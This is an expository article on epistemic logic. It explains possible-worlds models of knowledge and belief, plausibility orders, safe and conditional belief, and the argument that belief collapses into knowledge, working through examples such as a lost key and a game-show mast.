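# Plausibility-ordered models in epistemic logic: how knowledge, safe belief and defeasible belief differ

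## How do logicians model knowledge and belief with possible worlds?

Epistemic logic is the formal study of knowledge and belief. Logicians add to ordinary propositional logic a symbol K for "the agent knows that" and a symbol B for "the agent believes that". They then ask which principles the two should obey, such as whether someone who knows something also knows that she knows it, or whether she can believe something and its opposite at once. Medieval logicians discussed similar questions. The modern subject began with Georg Henrik von Wright's *An Essay in Modal Logic* (1951). Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) began the possible-worlds approach, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) treats Hintikka's book as the foundational text. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists now work in the field.

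Plausibility models, a later refinement of Hintikka's idea, have a relation that represents which possibilities an agent's information leaves open and an order that ranks those possibilities by how plausible she finds them. Logicians added the order because models with only the relation give wrong results when an agent discovers that she was mistaken.

### Worlds, propositions and accessibility

A possible world is a complete way things might be, as far as the model describes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zoe, who wonders what is in the yard. Let p stand for "there is a hen in the yard" and q for "there is a dog in the yard". If nothing else matters, there are four worlds: w₁ with both animals, w₂ with only the hen, w₃ with only the dog and w₄ with neither. A proposition is the set of worlds where it is true, so p is {w₁, w₂} and its negation is {w₃, w₄}.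 One proposition entails another when every world in the first is also in the second.

Suppose that the hen clucks all the time, that the dog never barks, and that Zoe has sharp ears but cannot see the yard. In fact there is a hen and no dog, so w₂ is the actual world. Zoe can rule out w₃ and w₄, because she hears clucking, but she cannot rule out w₁. Logicians represent her situation with an accessibility relation R, where wRv means that v is a world the agent cannot rule out if w is actual. From w₂ the accessible worlds are w₁ and w₂. Knowledge is truth throughout the accessible worlds:

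Kφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world v such that wRv.

At w₂, Zoe knows that there is a hen. She does not know that there is a dog, since q is false at w₂, and she does not know that there is no dog, since q is true at w₁. The formula ¬K¬q, "she does not know that there is no dog", means that she considers a dog possible. The clause also applies to Kp, since Kp is itself a formula. Kp is true at both w₁ and w₂, so Zoe knows that she knows there is a hen. By the same reasoning, she knows that she does not know whether there is a dog.

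A Kripke model, named after the logician Saul Kripke, consists of the worlds, the accessibility relation and the assignment of truth values to the basic sentences. The definition does not specify when a world v is accessible from a world w. On Hintikka's approach, v must be compatible with what the agent knows at w, which presupposes knowledge and does not explain it. In *Dynamic Epistemic Logic I*, Pacuit (2012) describes a reading of this kind as the most neutral one and gives others that start from something more basic. On one of these, from David Lewis, v is accessible from w when the agent has the same experiences and memories in both. Computer scientists can define accessibility more concretely. For a processor running part of a distributed program, v is accessible from w when the variables it can read have the same values in both. For a poker player, v is accessible from w when she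 holds the same cards in both. The relation is symmetric when defined by the player's cards, but need not be when defined by compatibility with what she knows.

### Principles and their conditions on the relation

Belief is defined in the same way as knowledge, but with its own accessibility relation. Bφ is true at w when φ is true at every world accessible from w by the belief relation, that is, at every world compatible with what the agent believes. These definitions alone allow knowledge to be false and beliefs to be contradictory. Whether either can happen depends on the properties of the relation, and each familiar principle about knowledge or belief corresponds to one such property.

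| Principle | Formula | Condition on R |
|---|---|---|
| Closure under implication (axiom K) | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | none |
| Factivity (axiom T) | Kφ → φ | reflexive: always wRw |
| Consistency (axiom D) | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | serial: for every w there is some v with wRv |
| Positive introspection (axiom 4) | Kφ → KKφ | transitive: if wRv and vRu, then wRu |
| Negative introspection (axiom 5) | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | Euclidean: if wRv and wRu, then vRu |

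Closure and the two introspection principles have counterparts for belief, with B in place of K. Positive introspection for knowledge is also called KK.

The match is exact in the following sense. Take a frame, which is a set of worlds with a relation and no truth values yet. A formula is valid on the frame if it is true at every world, however one assigns truth values to the basic sentences. Factivity is valid on a frame if and only if the relation is reflexive, and the proof takes two lines:

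- If R is reflexive and Kφ is true at w, then φ is true at every world accessible from w, and w is one of those.
- If R is not reflexive, some world w is not accessible from itself; let p be true at exactly the worlds accessible from w, and Kp is true at w while p is false there.

Proofs for the other rows follow the same pattern. The table also shows how some of the principles are related. For example, every reflexive relation is serial, so factive knowledge is also consistent, and consistency needs to be stated separately only for belief.

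Economists often state the same principles without formulas, as facts about sets. They treat belief as an operation that takes a set of worlds E to the set of worlds where the agent believes E. *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model* (2021) states negative introspection as an inclusion between two sets of worlds: every world where the agent does not believe E is a world where she believes that she does not believe E.

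### S4, S5 and KD45

Logicians build their systems by choosing from this list. All of these systems contain the tautologies of propositional logic, closure under implication, and the rule that if φ is a theorem, so is Kφ (or Bφ). S4 adds factivity and positive introspection, while S5 adds factivity and negative introspection. KD45, the usual logic of belief, adds consistency and both kinds of introspection but not factivity, since beliefs can be false.

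S5 does not need positive introspection as an axiom because it follows from the other two. *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness* (2025) has the derivation in full:

1. By factivity, K¬Kφ → ¬Kφ. Turned around, this is Kφ → ¬K¬Kφ.
2. Negative introspection, applied to the formula ¬Kφ, gives ¬K¬Kφ → K¬K¬Kφ. With step 1, Kφ → K¬K¬Kφ.
3. Negative introspection applied to φ, turned around, gives ¬K¬Kφ → Kφ. As this is a theorem, the agent knows it, and closure yields K¬K¬Kφ → KKφ.
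4. Steps 2 and 3 together give Kφ → KKφ.

Correspondingly, a reflexive and Euclidean relation must be an equivalence relation, meaning one that is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Suppose wRv. Reflexivity gives wRw, and from wRv and wRw the Euclidean condition gives vRw, so R is symmetric. Suppose wRv and vRu. Symmetry gives vRw, and from vRw and vRu the Euclidean condition gives wRu, so R is transitive. Conversely, if R is an equivalence relation and wRv and wRu, then vRw by symmetry and vRu by transitivity, so R is Euclidean. Frames with an equivalence relation therefore validate every axiom of S5, and by a standard theorem, the theorems of S5 are exactly the formulas valid on all such frames.

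An equivalence relation divides the worlds into groups whose members are all accessible from one another and from no world outside the group. Zoe's groups are {w₁, w₂} and {w₃, w₄}. Each group is an information cell, the set of worlds that the agent cannot tell apart given her information. Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015) point out in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* that an equivalence relation is the natural choice if accessibility means indistinguishability. Logicians then write the relation as ~. Knowledge in this sense is demanding, since the agent's information has to exclude every possibility of error.

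The accessibility relation for KD45 is different. Seriality ensures that at least one world is accessible from any world w. The Euclidean condition makes all the worlds accessible from w accessible from each other and from themselves, and transitivity ensures that no other worlds are accessible from them. These worlds therefore form a closed group, much like an information cell, except that w itself may lie outside it. All the agent's beliefs are true at every world in the group, so she believes that her beliefs are true, but some of them may be false at w if w lies outside the group.

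Philosophers disagree about how much of this suits knowledge. Hintikka accepted positive introspection because he thought that someone who commits herself to knowing φ also commits herself to holding on to φ whatever she learns later, so she still knows φ in every alternative compatible with her knowledge. He rejected negative introspection by a related argument. A situation in which she has learned more is an alternative to her present one, but her present one is not an alternative to it, because she now knows less. Accessibility is then not symmetric, and given factivity, negative introspection requires symmetry. Timothy Williamson has since argued against positive introspection too, for knowledge that rests on slightly inexact observation. Many computer scientists nonetheless use S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief, which is reasonable when they are modelling idealised reasoners with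 a full overview of their own information.

All of these systems share one idealisation. Closure is valid in every Kripke model, whatever the accessibility relation. Together with the rule for theorems, it implies that an agent knows everything that follows logically from what she knows, and believes everything that follows from what she believes. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Hintikka saw from the start that ordinary people don't fit the formalism, and wrote that "the person in question may fail to see that p entails q". His first answer was to change the description. If someone knows the axioms of a mathematical theory but denies one of its remote theorems, her denial is "indefensible", though she is neither irrational nor dishonest. Some later proposals admit impossible worlds, where the laws of logic can fail and which a limited reasoner may mistake for real possibilities.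 Others separate implicit knowledge from explicit knowledge, which also requires that the agent be aware of the proposition. The simplest course is to read K and B as what an agent's information and convictions commit her to, whether or not she has worked it out.

### When a true announcement wrecks belief

A more specific problem arises when the agent learns something. The simplest way to model learning is to have a fully reliable source announce a true sentence, and to delete every world where it is false. This works for Zoe. If someone truthfully tells her that there is no dog, we delete w₁ and w₃. The only world still accessible from w₂ is then w₂ itself, so she now knows that the hen is alone.

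Van Benthem and Smets (2015), in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*, give the smallest possible model of an agent with a false belief. In it, p is true at the actual world, w, and false at the only other world, v. The belief relation has two arrows, one from w to v and one from v to itself. It is serial because an arrow leaves each world, and it is transitive and Euclidean because every arrow ends at v and v is accessible from itself. This makes it a KD45 model. Only v is accessible from w, so at w the agent's beliefs are consistent, but she falsely believes ¬p.

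Then the reliable source announces p. This removes v, where p is false, along with both arrows, leaving only w, with no accessible worlds. The agent believes φ if φ is true at every accessible world, and this holds trivially for any φ when there are none. She now believes p, as she should, but she also still believes ¬p and every other sentence of the language, including contradictions.

The collapse happens exactly when the agent believed the announced sentence to be false. If she had considered it possible, at least one accessible world would have survived. Nor can it happen to knowledge in S5: the actual world survives every true announcement, and it is accessible from itself. Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, states the contrast in general terms. True announcements never lead out of the class of S5 models, or out of the class K45, which is KD45 without consistency,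 but they can lead out of KD45. The culprit is seriality. Transitivity and the Euclidean condition require an arrow only where other arrows are already present, and deleting worlds cannot break a condition of that form. Seriality requires that some accessible world exist, and the announcement may delete the last one. (If the source may lie and the agent believes it anyway, S5 loses its immunity as well, as *Classification of σ-validity in iterated announcements* (2026) notes.)

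Requiring beliefs to stay consistent does not solve the problem. *Some Truths Are Best Left Unsaid*, by Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, adds the standard axioms for announcements to a logic with axiom D and requires its theorems to remain true after every announcement. Suppose the agent believes φ. Under the announcement axioms, a truthful announcement of ¬φ would leave her believing a contradiction, which the requirement rules out. So ¬φ cannot be truthfully announced, which means that φ is true. The result is Bφ → φ, the factivity axiom, so a logic meant for fallible belief no longer allows false beliefs.

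Logicians have tried several repairs. Balbiani and colleagues allow an announcement only if the resulting model still meets the conditions of the logic, so in the two-world case nobody can announce p. Van Ditmarsch develops another option, in which the agent ignores whatever contradicts her present beliefs. She stays consistent, but she goes on believing ¬p after a reliable source has told her otherwise. Neither repair lets her give up ¬p and believe p, which would be the sensible response. The belief relation contains only the worlds she currently believes in, with no information about which worlds she should believe in if those are eliminated. Van Benthem and Smets therefore change the models themselves. They rank all the worlds that the agent's information leaves open, including w, by plausibility, so that w can take v's place when v is eliminated.

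## How does a plausibility order turn one body of information into beliefs?

A plausibility model divides the worlds into information cells, as an S5 model does, and ranks the worlds inside each cell. The agent knows what is true throughout her cell and believes what is true at the top of the ranking. The definition that van Benthem and Smets use has four components when there is only one agent:

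- a nonempty set W of worlds;
- an equivalence relation ~, where v ~ w means that her information does not let her tell v from w;
- a plausibility order ≽, where v ≽ w means that she finds v at least as plausible as w;
- a valuation, which assigns to each basic sentence the set of worlds where it is true.

World v is strictly more plausible than w, written v ≻ w, when v ≽ w holds and w ≽ v does not. If both hold, the two worlds are tied. The order must meet three conditions:

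1. She compares only worlds in the same cell: if v ≽ w, then v ~ w.
2. Inside each cell, the order is reflexive (w ≽ w), transitive (if u ≽ v and v ≽ w, then u ≽ w) and connected (for any two worlds, v ≽ w or w ≽ v).
3. The order is well-founded: every nonempty set of worlds from a cell has a most plausible member, that is, one with no strictly more plausible member above it.

Write Best(w) for the set of most plausible worlds in the cell of w. The two attitudes then have these clauses:

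Kφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world v such that v ~ w.

Bφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world in Best(w).

The direction of the symbols varies between authors. Many specialists in belief revision put the most plausible worlds at the bottom. In *Revisable Justified Belief*, Baltag, Renne and Smets (2015) trace this convention to Adam Grove's picture of concentric spheres, with the most plausible worlds on the innermost one.

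### The lost key

Suppose a woman has lost her key. She let herself in with it an hour ago and has not been out since, so her information guarantees that it is in the house. The house has four rooms, which gives four worlds, listed here from most to least plausible:

| World | Where the key is | On the ground floor? | In a room with a window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | kitchen | yes | yes |
| h | hall | yes | no |
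| s (actual) | study | yes | yes |
| b | bedroom | no | yes |

All four worlds are in one cell, and her order is k ≻ h ≻ s ≻ b. Worlds where the key is somewhere else, such as in the car, are in other cells and don't affect what she knows or believes at s.

She knows that the key is in the house, because this is true at all four worlds. She does not know that it is on the ground floor, because the key is upstairs at b, which is in her cell. Her beliefs depend only on k, since Best(s) = {k}. She therefore believes that the key is on the ground floor, in a room with a window, and in the kitchen. The first two beliefs are true at s and the third is false.

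The order below k has no effect on these beliefs, so she would believe the same things about the key if she ranked the bedroom second and the hall last. The lower ranks matter when she learns something. If a reliable source tells her that the key is not in the kitchen, we delete k, and h becomes the most plausible world. Her beliefs change but stay consistent, whereas the belief relation of the previous section would have had no arrows left.

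*Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (Bozdag and Roy, 2025) relies on this difference between leaving a world open and finding it plausible. In a puzzle due to Harvey Lederman, two players on a game show both see a mast 300 cm tall, and it seems public between them that it is taller than 100 cm. But each judges heights only to within some margin, so each leaves open that the mast looks slightly shorter to the other, who would in turn leave open a still shorter height. After enough steps the height falls below 100 cm, so the players lack common knowledge in the usual sense, which requires that each know that the other knows, and so on without end. Bozdag and Roy use a variant of plausibility models to argue that the players can still have reasons to believe, at every level, that the mast is taller than 100 cm, because a player can leave a lower height open without having any reason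 to believe in it.

### Strict orders, ties and incomparable worlds

Some authors begin with ≻ instead of ≽. Under the conditions above the choice makes no difference, because each order determines the other. The definition of ≻ already gives one direction. For the other, let v ≽ w hold when v and w share a cell and w ≻ v fails. This yields a reflexive, transitive and connected order provided that ≻ is a strict weak order within each cell, which means that it meets three conditions:

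- It is irreflexive: w ≻ w never holds. This makes ≽ reflexive.
- It is transitive. Together with irreflexivity, this prevents v ≻ w and w ≻ v from both holding, so at least one of v ≽ w and w ≽ v holds, and ≽ is connected.
- If u ≻ w, then every other world v in the cell satisfies u ≻ v or v ≻ w. This makes ≽ transitive.

The third condition, which is the least familiar, makes ≽ transitive. Suppose u ≽ v and v ≽ w, so that neither v ≻ u nor w ≻ v holds. If w ≻ u held, the condition would require one of these to hold as well. So w ≻ u fails, which means that u ≽ w.

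Without the third condition, ≻ is only a strict partial order. *Defeasible Modalities* (2013) uses such an order, with well-foundedness added. When ≻ leaves two possibilities unrelated, it does not always show whether the agent finds them equally plausible or has no view about how they compare, which makes them incomparable. Suppose the woman ranks the kitchen above the bedroom, and ≻ relates the hall to neither. The hall cannot be tied with both, since the kitchen and the bedroom would then be tied with each other. So the hall is incomparable with at least one of them, but ≻ does not show which. A non-strict order that need not be connected distinguishes ties from incomparability, because h ≽ k and k ≽ h both hold if the hall and the kitchen are tied, and neither holds if they are incomparable.

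Belief is the same in either case, because Best(w) depends only on which worlds have something strictly above them. Demey's *Some Remarks on the Model Theory of Epistemic Plausibility Models* (2011) compares two models with two worlds each, where p is true only at the actual world. In the first, the worlds are incomparable, and in the second, the agent at the actual world finds them equally plausible. Every formula about knowledge and belief, including belief conditional on new information, has the same truth value at corresponding worlds of the two models. But safe belief requires truth at every world in the cell at least as plausible as the actual one, so the agent safely believes p in the first model but not in the second, where p is false at the tied world.

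### Recovering the cells from the order

The relation ~ in the definition of a plausibility model is redundant, because the first two conditions on the order imply that v ~ w holds if and only if v ≽ w or w ≽ v. If one world is at least as plausible as another, the first condition places them in the same cell. If two worlds share a cell, connectedness ensures that one is at least as plausible as the other. Van Benthem and Smets therefore drop ~ and work with the order alone. Andersen, Bolander and colleagues do the same in *Bisimulation and expressivity for conditional belief, degrees of belief, and safe belief* (2016), but they do not list connectedness as a separate condition. Instead, they require every nonempty set of comparable worlds to have a member at least as plausible as all the others. For a set of two worlds, this means that one is at least as plausible as the other.

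The method fails if some worlds in a cell are incomparable. Suppose the woman ranks the kitchen above both the hall and the study but cannot compare those two. Comparability is then not transitive, and so not an equivalence relation, because the hall and the study are each comparable with the kitchen but not with each other. Baltag and colleagues put two worlds in the same group when a chain of comparisons links them, which gives the right cell here. But if she had not ruled out the bedroom and did not compare it with any other room, even their method would put b in a group of its own. She would then count as knowing that the key is on the ground floor, which her information does not establish.

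A strict order alone is not enough to determine the cells either, even if no worlds within a cell are incomparable. If a model has only two worlds and ≻ relates neither to the other, they may be tied within one cell, where the agent cannot tell them apart, or lie in separate cells, where she always can.

Authors therefore differ over which notions to take as basic. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I* reports that Philippe Lamarre and Yoav Shoham derive both knowledge and belief from plausibility. Its own framework starts from knowledge and plausibility and defines belief from them. Keeping ~ explicit has the advantage that the account of knowledge does not change if one later allows incomparable worlds.

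### Which principles hold, and why

The principles for K follow from ~ alone. Those for B, and those that connect the two, follow from three facts about the most plausible worlds:

- (a) Best(w) is part of the cell of w. This is immediate from the definition.
- (b) Best(w) is never empty. This follows from well-foundedness, since a cell contains at least one world.
- (c) If v ~ w, then Best(v) = Best(w). The two worlds have the same cell because ~ is an equivalence relation, and the model has only one order for each cell.

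Here are the proofs, with the assumptions that each one uses.

1. Factivity of knowledge, Kφ → φ. The previous section proved this for every reflexive relation, and ~ is reflexive.
2. Positive introspection for knowledge, Kφ → KKφ. Suppose Kφ is true at w, and take any v in the cell. By transitivity, every world that she cannot tell apart from v is also one that she cannot tell apart from w, so φ is true there. Kφ is therefore true at v, and since v was arbitrary, KKφ is true at w.
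3. Negative introspection for knowledge, ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ. If Kφ is false at w, then φ is false at some world u in the cell. By symmetry and transitivity, u belongs to the cell of every v with v ~ w. So Kφ is false at each such v, and K¬Kφ is true at w.
4. Knowledge implies belief, Kφ → Bφ. If φ is true throughout the cell, it is true in the part of the cell that makes up Best(w). This uses only (a).
5. Consistency of belief, Bφ → ¬B¬φ. By (b), Best(w) contains some world. If she believed both φ and ¬φ at w, both would be true at that world, which is impossible.
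6. She knows what she believes, Bφ → KBφ. If φ is true throughout Best(w), then by (c) it is true throughout Best(v) for every v in the cell. So Bφ is true at every such v.
7. She knows what she does not believe, ¬Bφ → K¬Bφ. If φ is false somewhere in Best(w), then by (c) it is false somewhere in Best(v) for every v in the cell.
8. Positive and negative introspection for belief, Bφ → BBφ and ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ. These follow from the two previous results, because whatever she knows she also believes.

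Beliefs are also closed under implication, because ψ is true at every world in Best(w) whenever φ and φ → ψ are. K therefore obeys S5 and B obeys KD45. The worlds in Best(w) form the closed group described in the previous section, which every KD45 model has. The actual world may lie outside this group, as s lies outside {k}. At all four worlds of the example, the woman believes that the key is in the kitchen, so she knows that she believes this, even though the belief is false.

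As long as each cell has a most plausible world, none of these proofs relies on the order being connected or even transitive. An agent can therefore satisfy all of these principles even if she cannot compare some of her worlds.

Fact (c) is the assumption most open to dispute. The order is part of the agent's state of mind, so using one order for a whole cell means assuming that her information settles which order she has. Demey calls such models uniform and finds the resulting introspection plausible, but van Benthem and Smets consider it debatable. If the order could vary between worlds in the same cell, as in some models discussed later, she might believe something without knowing that she does.

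### When no world is most plausible

Consistency of belief depends on well-foundedness. Suppose a friend says that he is thinking of a natural number, and the agent finds each number less plausible than the next. There is one world for each number, all in the same cell, with 1 ≻ 0, 2 ≻ 1, 3 ≻ 2 and so on. Each world has a strictly more plausible one, so Best(w) is empty. Every formula is then trivially true at all the most plausible worlds, so the agent believes both that the number is even and that it is odd, and principle D fails. Lorini (2021), in *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*, allows such chains and accepts that Bφ and B¬φ can both be true. The same collapse followed a true announcement in the previous section, but here it happens without one.

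A finite cell always has a most plausible world, because an ascending chain in it must stop. In an infinite cell, well-foundedness is a stronger condition than axiom D needs. D, which requires beliefs to be consistent, needs only a most plausible world in each cell, while well-foundedness requires one in every nonempty set of worlds. Suppose the agent finds it most plausible that her friend is bluffing and has no number in mind. That world is more plausible than all the number worlds, so her present beliefs are consistent. But the set of number worlds still has no most plausible member. If she truthfully learns that he does have a number in mind, the bluffing world is eliminated, no most plausible world remains, and her beliefs become inconsistent.

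The stronger condition also matters for present beliefs if worlds can be incomparable. Suppose she cannot compare the bluff with any of the numbers. No world is strictly above the bluff, and every number has another above it, so the bluff is the only world in Best(w). She would then count as believing that her friend is bluffing, although she does not rank bluffing above any number. Well-foundedness excludes this model because the set of number worlds has no most plausible member.

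Board (2002), in *Dynamic Interactive Epistemology*, compares well-foundedness with David Lewis's limit assumption, which requires a most plausible member only for sets that some formula describes. The limit assumption is enough to give every formula sensible truth conditions, but Board adopts well-foundedness, the stronger condition, so that the conditions on worlds and orders do not depend on what a particular language can express. The two conditions differ in a model Board constructs, whose worlds correspond to the maximal consistent sets of formulas. Some of its orders contain endless chains and so are not well-founded, yet the formulas valid in the model are exactly the theorems of Board's basic logic of belief revision.

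Another way to avoid the collapse is to change the clause for belief. Baltag and colleagues give a clause for belief under a condition which, when the condition is trivial, amounts to this:

Bφ is true at w if and only if, for every world x in the cell of w, there is some y ≽ x such that φ is true at every world z ≽ y.

In other words, from any world in the cell, one can move up the plausibility order to a point from which φ stays true. If the order is well-founded, this is equivalent to φ being true at the most plausible worlds. *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures* (2013) expresses this condition in a single formula, with one operator that ranges over all worlds and another that ranges over those at least as plausible as the current one.

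In the original number example, the agent now believes that the number is greater than 100, because from any world one can go up past 100, and all higher numbers are also greater than 100. She does not believe that it is even or that it is odd, since even and odd numbers alternate forever. She can never believe both φ and ¬φ. If she did, φ would be true everywhere above some world y, and from y one could go up to a world above which ¬φ is always true, so both would be true there. Any finite collection of her beliefs can be true together, but the whole infinite collection cannot, because she believes for each n that the number is greater than n, and no natural number is greater than every n. Well-foundedness rules this out as well, since all her beliefs are then true at any world in Best(w).

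### An operator for strictly more plausible worlds

The strict order also has an operator of its own, which makes it possible to define belief from knowledge and plausibility. Let [≻]φ mean that φ is true at all strictly more plausible worlds:

[≻]φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world v in the cell of w such that v ≻ w.

In the lost-key model, "the key is in the kitchen or the hall" is true at k and h, the two worlds above s. So [≻] of that sentence is true at s, although the sentence itself is false there. The operator is therefore not factive. At k there are no strictly more plausible worlds, so [≻]φ is true for every φ, including the contradiction ⊥. At the other three worlds, [≻]⊥ is false because k is above them. In general, [≻]⊥ is true at exactly the most plausible worlds of a cell, which gives a definition of belief:

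Bφ ↔ K([≻]⊥ → φ).

The right-hand side means that φ is true at every world in the cell where [≻]⊥ holds, that is, where no world is strictly more plausible. Only k satisfies [≻]⊥, and "the key is on the ground floor" is true at k, so the woman believes it. Demey states a more general equivalence for conditional belief, which reduces to this one when the condition is trivial. The equivalence needs a single order for each cell, because K ranges over every world in the cell and [≻]⊥ must pick out the same most plausible worlds each time. Lorini expresses the same definition in a language for describing programs.

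The operator [≻] can express something that the others cannot. Demey proves this with two models, each with two worlds w and v in a single cell, where every basic sentence is true at both worlds. In the first model v ≻ w, and in the second the worlds are tied. Knowledge, belief, conditional belief and safe belief all depend on what is true at certain worlds, so Demey can show by induction that no formula built from these operators distinguishes the models. But [≻]⊥ is false at w in the first model and true at w in the second.

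If the order is well-founded, [≻] obeys Löb's axiom:

[≻]([≻]φ → φ) → [≻]φ.

The axiom comes from provability logic, where the operator means "it is provable that". *Unifying Sequent Systems for Gödel-Löb Provability Logic via Syntactic Transformations* (2024) credits Krister Segerberg with showing that this axiom, added to the basic modal logic K, yields all the formulas valid when the accessibility relation is transitive and has no endless chains. (This K is the name of a logic, not the knowledge operator.)

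*Intuitionistic Gödel-Löb logic, à la Simpson* (2023) describes the axiom as a kind of induction principle, and the lost-key model shows why. Suppose the first part of the axiom is true at b. Then at each of k, h and s, φ is true if it is true at every world above that one. No worlds are above k, so φ is true at k. So it is also true at h, since k is the only world above h, and then at s. φ is therefore true at every world above b, which is what [≻]φ means at b.

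To prove this in general, suppose that [≻]([≻]φ → φ) is true at w but [≻]φ is false there. Then φ is false at some world above w, and by well-foundedness we can choose a most plausible such world, v. Every world above v is also above w, by transitivity, so φ is true there by the choice of v. Hence [≻]φ is true at v. Since v is above w, [≻]φ → φ is also true at v, so φ is true at v, which contradicts the choice of v.

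Conversely, we can falsify the axiom if there is an endless chain. Let φ be false at exactly the worlds of the chain. Each of these worlds has another above it where φ is false, so [≻]φ is false all along the chain, and [≻]φ → φ is true there. The implication is also true everywhere else, because φ is true there. Therefore, [≻]([≻]φ → φ) is true at the first world of the chain, but [≻]φ is false.

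Löb's axiom also yields the counterpart of positive introspection, [≻]φ → [≻][≻]φ, which corresponds to the transitivity of ≻. The derivation substitutes φ ∧ [≻]φ for φ in the axiom. If φ is true at a world, so is [≻](φ ∧ [≻]φ) → (φ ∧ [≻]φ), because [≻](φ ∧ [≻]φ) implies [≻]φ. So if [≻]φ is true, the axiom's antecedent is true, and the axiom gives [≻](φ ∧ [≻]φ), which implies [≻][≻]φ.

Despite this, [≻] cannot represent an attitude like knowledge or consistent belief. Consistency would require ¬[≻]⊥ to be a theorem. This formula is equivalent to [≻]⊥ → ⊥, so [≻]([≻]⊥ → ⊥) would also be a theorem, and Löb's axiom would give [≻]⊥, a contradiction. Consistency fails because well-foundedness requires the order to have a top, where [≻]⊥ is true. The operator describes the agent's ranking, and it must be combined with K to give an account of belief.

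### The same principles without an order

*A Semantics for Belief in Simplicial Complexes* (Bjorndahl and Sink, 2026) obtains the same principles from a geometric model. A simplicial complex consists of points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, joined at shared corners or sides. The largest pieces, called facets, serve as worlds. Each corner belongs to one agent and represents a perspective she might have, and every facet has exactly one corner for each agent. An agent cannot tell apart facets that share her corner, so she knows what is true at all of them.

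The lost key example takes this form if we add a flatmate who put the key away and knows which of the four rooms it is in. The woman has the same perspective wherever the key is, so she has one corner, while the flatmate has four, one for each room. The complex is a star of four edges that all meet at the woman's corner, so she cannot tell them apart. The flatmate can, because each of the flatmate's corners lies on only one edge.

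Bjorndahl and Sink model belief by giving each agent a smaller complex inside the large one. An agent believes what is true at every facet that contains her corner and belongs to her smaller complex. The woman's smaller complex consists of the kitchen edge and its endpoints. The actual facet, the study edge, is outside it, so her belief that the key is in the kitchen can be false.

Facts (a) to (c) have counterparts here. The facets that determine her beliefs are among those she cannot rule out, and they depend only on her corner, which is the same throughout her cell. Bjorndahl and Sink also require each of an agent's corners to lie on some facet of her smaller complex, which keeps her beliefs consistent. They prove that a logic combining S5 for knowledge with KD45 for belief is sound and complete for these models. The logic also includes the principles that knowledge implies belief and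 that an agent knows what she does and does not believe.

Each agent needs a smaller complex of her own. If two agents shared one, each would believe that whatever the other believes is true, so neither could consider the other mistaken. An earlier simplicial account of belief had a different problem, which is that knowledge does not imply belief. Adding that principle to the account makes knowledge and belief coincide when each facet has one corner per agent.

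The smaller complex corresponds to Best(w) and does not rank the facets it leaves out. In the star, the hall, study and bedroom edges all have the same status for the woman, whereas the plausibility order ranks the hall next after the kitchen.

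## Can someone wrongly believe that she knows?

People sometimes believe they know things that they do not know. An agent in a plausibility model can have false beliefs about the world, but she is never wrong when she believes that she knows something, in the sense of K. Three of the principles proved in the previous section rule out such mistakes without any appeal to the plausibility order. Adding a fourth principle, which many philosophers find attractive, would rule out false beliefs altogether.

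### How belief collapses into knowledge

The three principles are negative introspection for knowledge, the consistency of belief, and the principle that knowledge implies belief. The argument starts from an agent who does not know φ:

1. ¬Kφ, by assumption.
2. K¬Kφ, by negative introspection.
3. B¬Kφ, because she believes whatever she knows, including that she does not know φ.
4. ¬BKφ, because otherwise she would believe both Kφ and its negation.

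So ¬Kφ implies ¬BKφ. The contrapositive is BKφ → Kφ, which means that if she believes that she knows φ, she knows φ. Aucher (2014), in *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief*, credits the observation to the logician Frans Voorbraak. Wiśniewski (2025), in *Doxastic Arrogance Paradox*, calls it the Paradox of the Perfect Believer. The derivation does not use factivity, but if knowledge is also factive, BKφ → φ follows. To show how odd this is, Wiśniewski points out that a mathematician could then prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, merely by saying that she believes she knows it.

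The fourth principle is Bφ → BKφ, meaning that whoever believes φ believes that she knows φ. This is plausible if belief means conviction, since someone who is certain of φ will think she knows it. But together with BKφ → Kφ it implies Bφ → Kφ, so every belief is knowledge and, by factivity, true. Halpern (1996), in *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?*, traces this argument to Wolfgang Lenzen's 1978 survey of epistemic logic.

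Wiebe van der Hoek proved that the collapse needs all four principles. Four two-world models are enough to show this. In each, p is false at the actual world w and true at the other world, v.

| Principle that fails | Accessible for knowledge | Accessible for belief |
|---|---|---|
| Negative introspection | from w: w and v; from v: only v | from both: only v |
| Knowledge implies belief | from each world: only itself | from both: only v |
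| Belief implies belief that one knows | from both: w and v | from both: only v |
| Consistency of belief | from each world: only itself | from both: none |

The other three principles hold in each model, and at w the agent believes p without knowing it. The last model has little appeal, because an agent with no accessible worlds believes every sentence. Logicians have therefore focused on the first three models.

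Anyone who gives up negative introspection must also give up a related principle, ¬φ → K¬Kφ, which says that when φ is false, the agent knows that she does not know it. Wiśniewski uses this principle to replace the first two steps of the argument. The other steps go through as before and give BKφ → φ, and adding the fourth principle again turns every belief into knowledge. The replacement principle corresponds to symmetry of the accessibility relation. Within S4 it is equivalent to negative introspection, so rejecting one means rejecting the other, but someone who rejects both positive and negative introspection has to reject it separately. Wiśniewski leaves open whether this version of the collapse also needs all four of its principles. The same four models show that it does, since the relation for knowledge is symmetric in all of them except the first.

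### Giving up negative introspection

Lenzen's *Epistemologische Betrachtungen zu [S4, S5]* (1979) argues against negative introspection with the example of Columbus. When Columbus reached the Caribbean islands, he did not know that he had landed in India, because he had not. But he was convinced that he had, so we can hardly expect him to have known that he did not know it. Hintikka's objection, from the first section, does not depend on false beliefs. He denies that people can always discover what is possible, for all they know, just by working out the consequences of what they already know (quoted in Wampler-Doty, *Introducing a Logic of False Lemmas*).

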